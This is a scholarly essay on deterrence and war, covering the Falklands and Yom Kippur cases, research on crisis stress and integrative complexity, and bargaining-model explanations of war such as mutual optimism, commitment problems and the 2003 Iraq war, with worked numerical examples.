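Suppose the junta valued the islands at 100 and had a 0.2 chance of winning a war in which it would suffer losses of 60. Attacking is then worth 100 − 140*q*, where *q* is the probability that Britain would fight. With *S* at 0, a threat deters if *q* is above about 0.71. If the junta put *q* at 0.1, the invasion seemed worth 86. Had it known that Britain would fight, it would have valued the invasion at −40. By Arthur Stein's test, the mistake mattered, because correct beliefs would probably have changed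 the decision. Sadat's attack is different because he expected to have to fight.

Lebow thought the junta's mistake was motivated. Its members were in trouble at home and had raised hopes of recovering the islands, so they needed to believe they could take them with little loss. They also expected more from the United States than it was likely to give. Galtieri had visited Washington twice in 1981, and the Franks committee thought Argentina had probably come to believe the Americans would not actively oppose an invasion. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Mendez, reportedly told the junta on 26 March that most votes in the United Nations Security Council would go against Argentina, but the junta went ahead.

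The weakness in this argument is that an impartial observer might have made the same mistake about Britain. With the numbers above, an observer who considered all of Britain's signals and put *q* as high as 0.5 would still have expected the invasion to be worth 30. Even the British cabinet hadn't decided what to do before the invasion. On 31 March, Thatcher had the navy prepare a task force without committing herself to sending it, and the cabinet didn't agree to send it until the evening of 2 April.

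Orme's criticism of Lebow therefore fits the Falklands very well. Paul's conditions fit too, since the junta planned a quick seizure with limited aims and hoped that Britain would negotiate afterwards. Freedman and Gamba-Stonehouse emphasise how badly each side read the other's signals, which could happen without wishful thinking on either side.

The explicit warnings came too late to be a fair test of deterrence. When intelligence on 31 March indicated that an invasion was imminent, Thatcher asked President Reagan to intervene and said he could tell Galtieri that Britain would not escalate the dispute or start fighting. The assurance was meant to calm the junta, but it may also have made Britain seem less dangerous. Galtieri at first refused to take Reagan's call. When they finally spoke, Reagan told him that the British would regard an invasion as a reason for war, but intelligence indicates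 that the orders to occupy the islands had gone out on 1 April.

Galtieri may have been avoiding bad news when he refused to come to the phone. Or he may have known what Reagan would say and decided that it was too late to recall the fleet.

Britain's military preparations risked provoking the attack they were meant to deter, as the spiral model describes. The British press reported on 31 March that a nuclear-powered submarine had sailed, and Costa Mendez complained to the British ambassador of an "unacceptable threat of the use of military force". On 1 April, the British defence committee decided not to send troops, partly because they would arrive too late and partly because sending them might trigger the invasion. By the end of March, any sign of a British force gave the junta a reason to invade sooner, although a force that arrived in January could have made it more cautious.

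The best evidence for self-deception may come from after the invasion. The task force left Britain on 5 April and took weeks to arrive. The junta could see that it had been wrong about Britain, yet it refused the compromises that the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, was trying to negotiate. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could a fear of losing power. Withdrawing after the celebrations in Buenos Aires might have brought down the government, which would have lowered *S* sharply. With *S* at −60, even a war worth −40 is the better choice. As with Japan in 1941, it can be hard to tell a desperate government that sees its situation clearly from one that is fooling itself.

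### The harder case for the theory

Egypt's attack is harder for rational deterrence theory to explain than Argentina's invasion of the Falklands. Britain kept a few dozen marines on the islands, announced that it was withdrawing its only regular patrol ship and gave no clear warning until the invasion fleet was at sea. The theory predicts that deterrence this weak will fail. But Israel had a stronger army than Egypt and had defeated it six years earlier, and Sadat fully expected Israel to fight.

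Zagare and Kilgour can reply that Sadat preferred a limited war to the status quo, so by their definition Israel's threat was not capable and deterrence had to fail. This reply is consistent, and it defends the theory without assuming that Sadat made a mistake. But it means that analysts could not have judged Israel's capability by comparing tanks and aircraft alone. They would also have had to know how much Sadat hated the status quo and how little territory would satisfy him, and Israel's analysts misjudged what he would settle for.

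Egypt is good evidence for Lebow and Stein's argument that a leader in need may attack despite a threat he believes, but poor evidence for motivated bias, since Sadat understood his opponent's strength and planned around it. Argentina's leaders did make the kind of mistake that Lebow describes, but Britain had given them so many reasons to make it that they may not have needed to deceive themselves. Kaufmann's method could help determine whether they did if historians had a good enough record of how the junta responded to signs that Britain would fight. There were few such signs before 26 March, when the junta appears to have decided to invade.

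## Whether stress and time pressure make crisis decisions worse

Immediate deterrence works only if a challenger's leaders weigh the defender's threat during a crisis, when they are likely to be frightened, tired and short of time. If those conditions impair their judgement, even a severe and clearly signalled threat can fail. The Argentine junta seems to have settled on its invasion within a week of the landing on South Georgia, while worrying that Britain would send more forces, whereas Sadat took about a year to prepare his war.

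### Too little stress and too much

Psychologists use "stress" for the anxiety or fear that people feel when something they value seems to be in serious danger. George (1986) summarised research on its effects in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*. Moderate stress tends to help, because people become more alert and look harder for information. Past a certain point, more stress makes them perform worse, so a graph of performance against stress looks like an upside-down U.

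According to George, people under acute stress overlook important parts of the situation and consider fewer options. They fall back on whatever worked before, stop looking for information too early and neglect the longer term. They also come to believe that they have hardly any choice but that the opponent can still prevent disaster.

The upside-down U can fit almost any evidence unless researchers measure stress separately from the quality of the decision. Otherwise they can infer that a cabinet was under moderate stress because it decided well, or acute stress because it decided badly. George warned that the turning point varies between people, tasks and occasions. Most of the experiments used students, often working alone on fairly simple tasks, whereas political leaders have advisers and long experience of hard decisions.

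Janis and Mann made more specific predictions. In what they called defensive avoidance, someone facing a painful choice avoids thinking about it. He may tell himself that nothing needs deciding yet, and so miss the chance to gather information or make plans. If he can't put the decision off, he may resort to bolstering, as Lebow thought many challengers had. Janis also described hypervigilance, in which someone close to panic searches frantically for a way out and takes whatever option seems likely to bring quick relief.

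These reactions affect deterrence differently. A challenger that keeps putting off its decision doesn't attack, while a hypervigilant one may attack on impulse. A defender that avoids a painful choice may never issue a warning. The British cabinet's delay in discussing the Falklands may be an example, though officials had not expected an attack so soon.

### Fear, ignorance and closing windows

A leader in a crisis may be frightened, lack the time to find out what the other side will do, or expect an attack to be harder next week than today. Writers on crises often treat these conditions as one, but only fear supports a psychological objection to rational deterrence theory. A calm, rational leader would also sometimes attack because he lacked information or because attacking would soon be harder.

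Suppose a challenger with the base numbers puts *q* at 0.75, so that attacking is worth 10, and the defender has offered a compromise worth 20. A calm leader accepts the compromise. A frightened leader whose attention has narrowed may forget the offer, compare 10 with the 0 he would get from leaving things alone, and attack. He had all the information he needed and could have waited, so the mistake was in his thinking.

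Now suppose nobody has offered a compromise and *q* is 0.8, so that attacking is worth 4. If the challenger had a month to find out whether the defender would fight, it would attack only if the defender would not. It puts the chance of that at one in five, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Without the month, the challenger reasons just as well but attacks at once, and war follows four times in five.

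A deadline can also change the value of waiting. Put *q* back at 0.75, and suppose talks have a 5 per cent chance of winning the challenger the whole province. If it can still attack should the talks fail, talking is worth

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5,

which is better than attacking now for 10. But if the defender's reinforcements will arrive next week and make an attack impossible, talking is worth only 5, so the challenger attacks today. The junta may have been in roughly this position after South Georgia, and it didn't need to panic to conclude that it had to hurry.

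Fear harms decisions more when time is short. George notes that people often recover from a bad first reaction. When President Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the crisis. A leader who has to respond within the hour may act before recovering.

### July 1914

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, looked for the effects of stress in the diplomatic messages that leaders of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia wrote before the First World War. Coders recorded, among other things, when the writers treated time as a factor in their decisions, and how they described their own options and those of their allies and enemies. The coders agreed well, with a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. Holsti then compared the messages written up to 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on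 Serbia, with those from the following week.

Early in the crisis, many leaders were not very worried. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, remembered going to bed feeling that things might blow over. In a later summary of the evidence, which George quotes, Holsti reported that as stress increased, leaders communicated far more and time pressure mattered more to them. They concentrated on immediate consequences and often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They thought they and their allies had few options left, while their enemies were still fairly free to choose. The kaiser, for example, told the tsar that the tsar could still avert the disaster and that he himself would not be responsible for it.

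Threats are unlikely to stop a war if each side is waiting for the other to give way. Holsti noticed that messages leaving it to the opponent to back down could also be a deliberate tactic, meant to give the opponent what Schelling called the "last clear chance" to avoid war. But the most private documents showed much the same pattern as the rest, and the conduct of the generals in Berlin and St Petersburg convinced Holsti that neither the Kaiser nor the Tsar was merely bluffing.

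By the last week, however, leaders felt they had few options partly because they had few left. The Russian generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone. When the kaiser wanted to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that "an army of a million cannot be improvised." Staff officers had drawn up the two countries' war plans before the crisis, so the stress of July can't explain these limits.

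Leaders had also come to see waiting as more dangerous. According to Holsti, none of the powers could cripple an enemy with a sudden blow, but in the final week leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and meant to. That belief gave them a good reason to hurry. Stress may help explain why so many leaders held it, but so may the mobilisations going on around them.

Some mistakes came before the worst of the stress. On 25 July, Tsar Nicholas approved a list of forces to mobilise and added the Baltic fleet in his own hand. None of his ministers pointed out that this would be a hostile act towards Germany. The fleet was no match for the German navy, but its torpedo boats alarmed the kaiser.

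Holsti also cited a contrary view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who concluded in 1941 that governments carefully weigh their chances and decide on war well before the fighting starts. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, accepts that the leaders in Vienna were under enormous stress in July 1914 but assumes that all their actions were premeditated. If that is right, stress does not explain why Austria attacked Serbia, although it may still help explain why nobody stopped the war from spreading.

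### Simpler reasoning before wars

Holsti's 1914 study covered one crisis, which ended in war, so it could not show whether leaders reason better in crises that end peacefully. Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, compared the crises of 1914 and 1950, which led to the First World War and the Korean War, with three that ended peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis. They scored leaders' messages for integrative complexity, which measures how people reason rather than what they conclude. A passage that allows for only one point of view scores 1, one that recognises two legitimate views scores 3, and one that also connects them, perhaps by describing a trade-off, scores higher (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock 2003, *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*).

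Suedfeld and Tetlock found significantly lower complexity in the crises that ended in war. As the crises reached their peak, complexity fell in 1914 and 1950, and held steady or rose in the other three. In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) found a similar drop in United Nations speeches about the Middle East in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, though not in speeches by Soviet representatives.

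Stress could produce these drops in complexity, but a leader who has already decided to fight also has less reason to discuss the other side's point of view. Before surprise attacks, the attacker's complexity falls but the victim's does not. This fits the idea that deciding on war leads to simpler reasoning, though planning an attack must be stressful too.

Leaders may also simplify their public statements on purpose, to look resolute. If so, their private remarks should stay complex. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found such a gap between public and private statements and three that did not. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1995), by Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, was one of the two that found a gap. The complexity of the Kennedy team's statements rose as the team weighed solutions, then fell as options closed off. President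 Kennedy and his brother Robert, who knew of the secret agreement to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, did not show the later fall. They may have been less strained because they could see a way out, or they may just have had more to think about.

Experiments are better evidence that stress itself can simplify people's reasoning. In one, university students reasoned less complexly when they heard stressful noise, which doesn't hide information or change the value of waiting. But simpler reasoning isn't always worse. Chamberlain reasoned in a comparatively complex way during the Munich conference, and Hitler, whose reasoning was simple, outmanoeuvred him.

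*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) used a computer program that approximates human scoring to study 142 crises between 1918 and 2019 involving the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union and Russia. Complexity was low before crises, and lower during those that began with violence. But it was higher when a country faced grave damage or a threat to its existence, when one would expect the most stress. A supporter of the upside-down U could reply that even these threats caused only moderate stress, which makes the idea hard to refute. Leaders with lower complexity also responded more harshly, but this relationship was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for how the crisis started and how grave the threat was.

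Morrison's 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, found that lower complexity was associated with more hostility, deaths and reliance on violence after controlling for several other variables. It found no significant relationship between complexity and who started the violence, the outcome that matters most for deterrence.

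Leaders' motives may be a better guide to whether a crisis ends in war than the complexity of their reasoning. *War Motives*, a set of slides, compares nine crises that led to war or military action with nine similar ones that ended more peacefully. The difference in complexity was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075), but language about power was much more common in the war crises (*p* < 0.001). In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 exaggerated such language when reporting the other side's statements and toned it down when reporting their own side's, so a reader in either capital would have found the enemy more threatening in these reports than in its actual words.

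### Good procedures and good outcomes

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making, such as failing to consider a reasonable range of options, and found that crises with more symptoms tended to end worse.

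In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), Welch re-examined Herek and colleagues' coding of the Cuban missile crisis and argued that they had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete. Welch also questioned their conclusions and their criteria for a good decision process. Herek and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). One miscoded case out of 19 need not change the overall result, but Welch had chosen the best-documented crisis of the set, so the coding of the others may be no more reliable. Historians also tend to look harder for blunders when a crisis has ended badly, which could make process and outcome look linked even if they were not.

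Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that stress caused the bad procedures. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) looked for the causes in the same 19 crises and identified five conditions, including closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. Neither stress nor shortage of time was among them. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. How a group was organised and handled information was related to the outcomes, but the situation it faced made very little difference to either the outcomes or the quality of its information processing. If stress usually ruined decisions, the situation should have mattered more.

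### Leaders who coped

Some leaders have broken down under the strain. George mentions that Stalin became depressed for a time after Germany invaded in 1941, and that the Israeli chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, temporarily gave up his duties before the 1967 war because of either stress or nicotine poisoning. A senior Kennedy administration official told George that two important members of the president's advisory group became passive and unable to do their jobs during the missile crisis. Their colleagues noticed and took over their work. A less obvious failure, such as an adviser who has stopped considering alternatives, would be harder to correct.

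In *State Behavior in International Crisis* (1979), Michael Brecher, a political scientist who directed a large project on crises, tested 23 hypotheses from earlier studies of 1914, Korea and Cuba against Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973. The evidence supported more than two-thirds of them. But in the first four volumes of case studies from his project, decision making in crises often improved or at least remained acceptable. George pointed out that these studies could not easily distinguish moderate from acute stress, so they don't refute the claim about acute stress. They do count against the simpler idea that crises generally make leaders decide badly.

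A government can also work better in a crisis than it normally does. George reports that organisations under stress often search more widely for information and spend less effort on bureaucratic manoeuvring, unless they have very little time. In that case, officials are likely to apply an existing plan even if it doesn't fit, as the armies of 1914 did.

Brecher attributed stress to a perceived threat to important values, time pressure and the probability of war. This describes a crisis well, but it makes it hard to tell whether a leader hurried because he was frightened or because he had a deadline. Newer research has not solved this problem. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, call rising stress the common theme of crises, but their analysis of 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 focuses on characteristics of states,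 such as military spending and alliances. They found that states were more likely to respond to escalation by escalating when the stakes were low, which is the opposite of what one would expect if grave danger made leaders lash out.

Experiments can separate stress from time pressure more cleanly. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer put participants under time pressure, but the participants had no reason to fear that a wrong answer would start a war. Their choices are therefore better evidence about the effects of time pressure than about the effects of fear.

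## How bargaining models of war took in misperception

In one of the examples above, a frightened leader went to war because he forgot that the defender had offered him a compromise, but calm leaders miss compromises too. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made explaining such failures the central puzzle for anyone who thinks that rational governments fight wars. War is costly, so two governments that could foresee how it would end would both do better to agree on that outcome beforehand.

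Achen and Snidal's inequality can't explain why states fight when both would prefer a settlement, because it compares attacking only with the status quo. In the earlier table, no threat could deter a challenger with a 0.7 chance of winning, because war was worth 10 to it and the status quo was worth nothing. But that challenger would rather have a slice of the province worth 15 than fight for all of it. If the defender also values the province at 100, it would rather keep the other 85 than fight a war it will probably lose.

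Lebow and Stein's account has the same gap. A leader who can't bear his present position needs it to change, but a concession from his adversary would change it with fewer losses than a war.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 1, which they can divide at any point. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and (1 − *p*) − *b* to B.

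If they settle, A gets a share *x* and B keeps 1 − *x*. A prefers this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, that is, if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, called the bargaining range, to fighting. With *p* at 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, however strong either side is. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A should get more of the territory without a war. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, concludes that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is. In rational deterrence theory, by contrast, a challenger becomes harder to deter as its chance of winning improves.

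This result depends on some assumptions about leaders, including that they do not like gambling. A leader who prefers an even chance of winning everything to a certain 60 percent would reject any settlement in the bargaining range. Fearon thought that few leaders had been like this, with Hitler a possible exception. Prospect theory suggests there may be more of them, since people who are trying to escape a loss tend to accept risks. Fearon also set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while other people suffer the losses, though he considered them very important in practice, so the model does not cover a president who fights because he will otherwise be overthrown.

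The two sides must also be able to divide what they are fighting over. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was which prince would become king of Spain, and presumably nobody thought of having the candidates take turns. But states can often trade one issue for another or pay the other side. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts. Fearon concluded that when governments can't divide something, the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the issue.

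### How optimism closes the range

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Scholars call this mutual optimism, meaning that the two sides expect to do so well in a war that they cannot both be right.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. If war costs each side 0.1, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will give no more than 0.5, so they fight. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the two sides' combined costs.

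| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each side | Least A accepts | Most B gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Settlement possible |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Settlement possible |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Settlement possible |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.3 | War |

In the last row, A expects to lose but still fights because B thinks A is even weaker than A thinks it is, and so offers too little. The fourth row has the same disagreement as the third, but A and B avoid war because it would be too costly.

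The model also shows how a shared bias could cause wars. If A and B would each win half the time, but each overrates its own chance by 0.11, their estimates differ by 0.22, which is enough to make them fight. These errors add up because each side's overconfidence makes it demand more, whereas random errors might cancel out.

### From misperception to private information

Blainey himself explained mutual optimism psychologically. He blamed moods "which cannot be grounded in fact", and a process by which nations evade reality. Fearon asked whether fully rational leaders could disagree in the same way, and considered three reasons for conflicting estimates. Emotion might bias leaders, as Blainey thought. War is so complicated that two competent staffs could study the same facts and reach different conclusions. Each side might also know something the other doesn't.

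Only the last of these fits a strict definition of rationality. The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. If they disagree, at least one must have private information. In a crisis, this means what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or exaggerate.

Differences in information can explain war only if governments have a reason to hide or exaggerate what they know. Since war is wasteful, two governments with different information could both gain by sharing it and then settling. But each also wants a good settlement, and a weak state gets a better one if its rival thinks it is strong. Weak states will therefore claim to be strong, so a rival has no reason to believe the claim, even from a strong state.

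A government can go to war by mistake without having reasoned badly. Suppose A and B dispute a territory and agree that A would win a war over it half the time. A's costs of war are 0.1, measured as a share of the territory's value. A doesn't know B's costs. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are 0.3, in which case B would give up as much as 0.8 of the territory to avoid war, and a 30 per cent chance that they are only 0.1, in which case B would give up no more than 0.6.

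A can demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it. Or it can demand 0.8, which is worth

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68,

since A gets 0.4 from a war. So it demands 0.8, and three times in ten there is a war. A historian who studied one of those wars would find that A had misjudged B's resolve. But A's estimate was accurate, and it took a sensible risk.

To prevent this, B has to do something that an unwilling state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Announcing that it is willing to fight isn't enough, because an unwilling state would say the same. These actions work because they make war more likely, so a government may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight.

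Fearon used July 1914 as an illustration. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the Germans expected Russia to say such things whether or not it meant them. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

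The Germans were hiding things too. Bethmann Hollweg didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do and pretended to support Grey's proposals for a conference. Fearon thinks this may be why Grey didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. Jervis might have said that Grey assumed Britain's position was obvious, but Grey had also been deceived.

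### Wars between sides that agree

Private information can't explain every war. Two governments may agree about their strength and resolve but still face a commitment problem, in which they can't make a lasting deal because one side would later gain by breaking it.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 a year. A has a 0.2 chance of winning a war this year and will have a 0.8 chance next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner of a war this year keeps the territory for both years. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If B waits, A can offer it the whole territory this year, which is worth 1, but next year A will be able to demand 0.9, leaving B with 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so B attacks.

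Both sides would prefer a deal in which B got 0.8 in each year. B would get 1.6 in total, and A would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from the war. But B knows that A would have every reason to break the deal next year. B fears the peace terms it would then have to accept, not an attack by A.

This explains part of what Lebow and Stein call "need". Japan's leaders in 1941 thought their military position would only get worse, and German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

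The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939, the Finns refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more. That is a good reason to think a concession dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the Finns who thought so also expected the Soviets to back down. This coincidence made Jervis suspicious.

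An advantage in striking first can also make a deal unstable. Fearon compared two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does. If war costs each side 0.1, A needs a share of at least 0.55 to keep the peace, but B will attack if A's share is above 0.45, so no division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubted that this had ever caused a war by itself, even in 1914. A first-strike advantage seems more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, making other bargaining problems harder to solve.

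### Can two rational sides both be optimistic?

By the late 1990s, a rationalist could answer most of the critics' evidence by arguing that leaders who misjudged their opponents had lacked information the opponents were hiding, and that leaders who felt cornered had faced commitment problems. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Stephen Walt complained that formal theorists in security studies often restated familiar ideas more precisely and seldom tested them. Fearon had acknowledged that his explanations weren't wholly new, and thought the task was to sort a long list of existing arguments into a coherent theory.

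The game theorists Fey and Ramsay (2007) raised a more damaging objection in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They argued that rational states can't both choose war out of optimism, even if they have private information. They began with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

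Alice shouldn't play a four, even though it beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. Bob would weigh the same odds and refuse to play with a three or less, so if he agrees to play, her four can at best tie. Bob can work this out too, so he won't play a four either. A five can then at best tie, so neither of them should play a five. That leaves only sixes, and they never play those because two players with sixes would pay the fee for a certain tie.

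A government about to fight should treat its enemy's willingness to fight as bad news about its own chances, because the enemy must have seen something encouraging. Fey and Ramsay proved that war cannot occur in equilibrium if both sides must choose it, both know that it is coming, and either can still opt for a settlement. Under those conditions, at least one side would prefer to settle.

They also found that war from mutual optimism is still impossible under some biases, such as ignoring an unwelcome report or failing to notice what the absence of a report implies. It becomes possible if a leader rules out what is actually true. A minister who throws away a report that the enemy is strong needn't cause a war if he still thinks the enemy might be strong, but he might cause one if he has convinced himself that the enemy can't be. Lebow's accounts of wishful thinking mostly describe leaders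 who have convinced themselves in this way, though the accounts don't usually distinguish the two cases.

Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that a crisis differs from a bet because a government can't avoid war with a dissatisfied rival just by walking away. It has to offer the rival something. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a government can avoid war without making such an offer. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each side, and the available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but the first can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to accept 0.2.

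In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, a satisfied state makes an offer to a dissatisfied state without knowing how strong that state is. War happens when the satisfied state offers little because it is fairly confident that its rival is weak, but the rival is strong and refuses. Under Slantchev and Tarar's definition, both sides are optimistic in this case.

Fey and Ramsay had objected that the refusal would itself reveal that the rival was strong, so the satisfied state would no longer be optimistic when the war began. Slantchev and Tarar showed that this is true only if there are just two possible strengths. Suppose the rival's chance of winning may be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. The rival will settle for a share of 0.15, 0.4 or 0.65, depending on its strength. If the satisfied state puts the probabilities of these strengths at 37, 33 and 30 per cent, its best first offer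 is 0.15. A refusal shows that the rival isn't weak. But the rival is slightly more likely to be of medium strength than strong, so the satisfied state would choose 0.4 for a second offer, and a strong rival would refuse that too.

Slantchev and Tarar are right that a government usually can't get peace just by asking for it. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as optimism. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay considered models in which either side can start a war, and found that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. But both pairs agree that a rational government should lower its estimate of its chances when its opponent turns out to be willing to fight, and historians can check whether governments do this.

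### Different starting beliefs

The argument so far assumes that the two sides would agree if they had the same information. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) drops this assumption. In its model, two countries start with different beliefs about which of them would eventually win, and they bargain while they fight.

Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new kind of tank will decide the next war, and B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. Both then watch a foreign war in which the tank does well, a result that is three times as likely if the tank is decisive as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, A should now put the chance at about 92 per cent and B at about 56 per cent. Neither has private information and both have updated correctly, but their estimates still differ widely.

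Opponents who disagree about their relative strength would need to see more fighting to agree, and they may have to fight each other to see it. Smith and Stam found that disputes are less likely to lead to armed conflict after a long war than after a short one, which makes sense if a long war teaches both sides more. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), Slantchev similarly argued that a war caused by disagreement about strength ends when the opponents have learned enough about each other. In his model, they learn from each other's offers as well as from battles.

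Fey and Ramsay objected in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005) that countries with different training, advisers and experience already have different information, so a theorist can explain their disagreement without assuming different starting beliefs. They also thought that explaining war by different starting beliefs came close to saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) denied that their use of different starting beliefs was an unnecessary departure from convention.

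Jonathan Kirshner had made a related point against Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000). He argued that experts who have read the same reports still disagree about how a war will go because there is no agreed way to predict one. Fearon had called this entirely plausible but classed it as bounded rationality, meaning that people reason as well as they can about something too complicated for them. If so, leaders can misjudge a war without wishful thinking or anyone hiding anything from them.

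A technical result from Fey and Ramsay may matter most to the dispute between deterrence theorists and their critics. They proved that for any model in which the players start with the same beliefs but process information badly, there is another in which they process it perfectly, start with different beliefs, and make the same choices. So a bargaining model can always represent a biased leader as an unbiased one with different starting beliefs, but his decision to fight can't show whether he was biased.

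### The Iraq war of 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 because it suspected that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion it became clear that he had no such weapons. The war is one of the best examples of misperception that critics of rationalist theories could cite.

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argued that the war was rational all the same. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been much harder to coerce, and Saddam couldn't credibly promise not to build a bomb in secret. If the United States could have seen everything he did, it could have deterred him by threatening to attack as soon as he started. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders no longer trusted their intelligence agencies to detect a threat in time, and the inspectors Saddam let back into the country in 2002 couldn't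 resolve their doubts.

Debs and Monteiro argue, roughly, that the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea because it expected a war with Iraq to do much less harm relative to the bomb it would prevent. Suppose the United States expected to lose 20 units from a war with Iraq and 500 from an Iraqi bomb. It should attack if it thinks there is more than a 4 per cent chance that Iraq will get a bomb. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but it could do terrible damage to South Korea with conventional weapons. If the United States expected to lose 200 units from a war there and only 300 from a North Korean bomb, the chance would have to be above 67 per cent.

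They also connect the invasion with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which says that the government should treat some unlikely disasters as if they were certain. The doctrine fits their argument badly, because a government that treats a one per cent chance as a certainty is not calculating expected utility. With the numbers above, preventing a one per cent chance of an Iraqi bomb is worth only 5, which doesn't justify a war that costs 20.

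In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), Lake argued that the theory explained only part of the Iraq War. He accepted that there was a real commitment problem, but argued that the two governments couldn't solve it, partly because the Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and partly because Saddam was addressing several audiences at once and couldn't signal accurately to all of them. Lake didn't think private information was an important obstacle. He wrote that the failures of information in Washington and Baghdad were "of their own making", since each side had deluded itself. He concluded that scholars needed a new behavioural theory of war. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he later called Debs and Monteiro's work an important addition to bargaining theory but disputed several of their points.

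Saddam's behaviour is easier for bargaining theory to explain than Lake allows. Saddam knew that he had no nuclear programme, but he kept others guessing because he wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to fear him. He therefore had private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, even though the United States was not the audience he most wanted to mislead. Debs and Monteiro also quote Jervis's judgement that, on the intelligence available, a responsible analyst could not have concluded that the weapons programmes had ended.

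Lake faulted Washington for not getting the best information about the cost of the war. Saddam wasn't hiding how hard it would be to govern Iraq, and American officials could have asked people who knew the country. Lake also faulted bargaining theory for leaving out the cost of governing a country after conquering it. If the occupation raised the cost of the war from 20 to 100, the United States should have attacked only if it thought an Iraqi bomb was at least 20 per cent likely. Debs and Monteiro admit that a rationalist theory can't explain why the administration considered an Iraqi bomb so dangerous.

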